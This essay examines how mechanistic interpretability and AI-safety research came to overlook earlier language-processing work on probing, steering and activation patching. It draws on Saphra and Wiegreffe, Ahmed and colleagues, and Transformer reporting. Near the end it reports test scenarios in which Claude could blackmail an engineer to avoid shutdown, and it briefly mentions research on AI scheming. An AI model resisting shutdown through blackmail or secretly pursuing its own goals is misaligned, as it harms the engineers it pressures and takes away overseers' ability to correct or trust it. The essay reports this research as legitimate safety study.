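Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. For example, a language model given the text ABABA tends to predict B. Researchers have explained this by finding components that locate an earlier A and others that identify what came after it.

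In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how mechanistic interpretability developed separately from older research on the same questions. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in a series of web articles that began in March 2020. He was studying networks that classify images, and wanted to distinguish his approach, which was new in that field, from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. In 2021 he and several colleagues, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models.

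Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the inner workings of language models since at least 2016. They had held a popular annual workshop on the subject since 2018, and from 2020 the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had a section for it. Until mid-2023, alignment researchers who took up this work later mostly shared their results on LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

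Saphra and Wiegreffe name close precedents for several of the newcomers' methods, along with problems that the older field had already found.

| Newer method | Earlier work | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model by adding a direction to its internal state | Arithmetic on the numbers that represent words, from 2013 | Some patterns in those numbers had no bearing on how models behaved |
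| Reading information from a model's internal state with a simple classifier, or "probe" | Probing studies, from 2016 | Badly designed probes seemed to find more in random numbers than in trained models |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many features, few of them active at once | Sparse representations of language, from 2018 | Researchers still need costly experiments to check that the features affect the output |

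The last column matters most because a researcher who reinvents probing loses only some time, but one who doesn't know about the random-number problem may publish a false result.

Some misplaced credit is easy to verify. In "activation patching", researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper in his popular guide from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Many guides and tutorials also listed no reading on language models from before 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would have missed most of the older work.

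### The complaint and the replies

Saphra and Wiegreffe quote complaints from social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the language-processing workshop, called a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others important, but complained that it left out about five years of work, including direct precedents and better methods for comparison.

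Belinkov was complaining about a paper, so blogging can't be the whole explanation. Not everyone involved fits neatly into the mechanistic camp, either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Hendrycks has called mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by their lead authors' networks and backgrounds, which makes it hard to separate the effect of blogging from that of belonging to a particular circle.

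All six complaints they quote date from 2023 and 2024, when mechanistic researchers were starting to publish at academic conferences. Until then, many language-processing researchers hadn't known that the mechanistic community existed. This counts against the visibility explanation, because the people best able to spot the gaps didn't read the forums, so informal publishing helped to hide them. Conference review had limits too. Mechanistic researchers mostly chose general machine-learning conferences over specialised language-processing ones, and so probably missed the referees most likely to recognise the precedents for their work.

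One reply is that the new work goes deeper. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that defenders of the mechanistic approach believe its detailed explanations give more insight into what models do. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of this. Earlier researchers had described individual components with predictable behaviour, while the explanation of ABABA shows how pairs of them work together. They also find that mechanistic researchers more often check by experiment whether a component causes the behaviour. But greater depth does not justify failing to cite earlier work, even if it makes the new work more valuable.

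Nanda conceded at a 2023 panel that his community's effort to publish in peer-reviewed venues had not extended to those specialising in language processing. This was partly because the ACL's preprint policy, which has since changed, had discouraged researchers who wanted to share results immediately.

The dispute had cooled somewhat by 2025. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the charge of rediscovery as an initial reaction and says the two communities have similar goals. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already noticed language-processing researchers calling their own work "mechanistic", partly because students and funders wanted it. That demand could lead researchers to relabel their work without changing what they read or cite. The survey found, however, that academics had not yet widely adopted the term.

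### Forums, conferences and the people who use them

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the wider AI safety community in a 2024 article in *First Monday*, a journal about the internet. They analysed four of its activities: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, announcing a talk on the unfinished research, said its main claim was that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The article opens with an imagined student who finds the field through its forums, takes a job building language models, and then reads safety papers that the community has posted on the same forums.

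If that story is typical, the student could become an expert in the field's own writing while reading little of what came before it. The article supports this as a description of how people enter the field, but Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the community sustains itself, not whom its members cite. They deliberately excluded most discussion of parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so it is hard to tell how unusual the community's habits are. Counting references in forum posts and papers by the same people would test more directly whether format matters.

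Researchers interviewed by Transformer gave practical reasons for avoiding conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend writing.

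The article also quotes a 2023 LessWrong post by David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listing the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing papers. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons prevents anyone from adding references to a blog post. But not knowing how to write a paper is a gap in training, and not wanting to write one suggests that nobody's job depended on it. Both fit the common-cause explanation well. Krueger's list is secondhand and doesn't show how common each reason was.

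Transformer is less reliable on citation itself. It reports that language-processing researchers were frustrated with newcomers who "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper quotes the phrase from Michael Saxon, who used it in 2023 about people who ignore the ACL's literature. Researchers can read a venue's papers without publishing there, or publish there without reading them, so Transformer's wording changes the complaint from one about reading to one about where people publish.

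A paper described in Transformer gives a better example of what an inward-looking field might miss. It warns that research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, may be repeating mistakes made in the 1970s by scientists who tried to teach language to apes. In both cases, the paper argues, a small group that hopes or fears it will find something could read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Someone searching for earlier work on AI deception would be unlikely to find studies of chimpanzees.

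### A laboratory post from 2026

AI companies now publish much of their safety research on their own websites. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists at least three research posts for May 2026. Companies may review such posts internally, but the reviewers don't necessarily look for earlier work that should have been cited. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked the company's papers and posts, mostly for how they would look rather than for rigour.

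*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), one of Anthropic's May posts, has eleven authors, including Olah, and reads much like a paper, with sections on methods, results and limitations. It reports tests of versions of Anthropic's model Claude in invented situations where the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such opportunities lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

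The main text has links but no reference list, and it identifies only one study by author name, that of Slocum and others. Its other references are to Anthropic's own earlier research. It doesn't name "deliberative alignment", a related and easily found method that OpenAI had described in December 2024. That method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Kutasov and colleagues instead turned off the model's private reasoning in these experiments and trained it on the explanations it gives to users, but both companies were teaching models the reasons behind good behaviour.

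A single post can't establish how AI companies usually cite, and a link may help a reader as much as a formal reference. But these authors were experienced researchers in contact with others in the field, and one of Olah's research programmes had already drawn complaints about missing precedents. They were writing for colleagues and competitors who probably knew OpenAI's method already, but a newcomer who started with the post would have to find it some other way.
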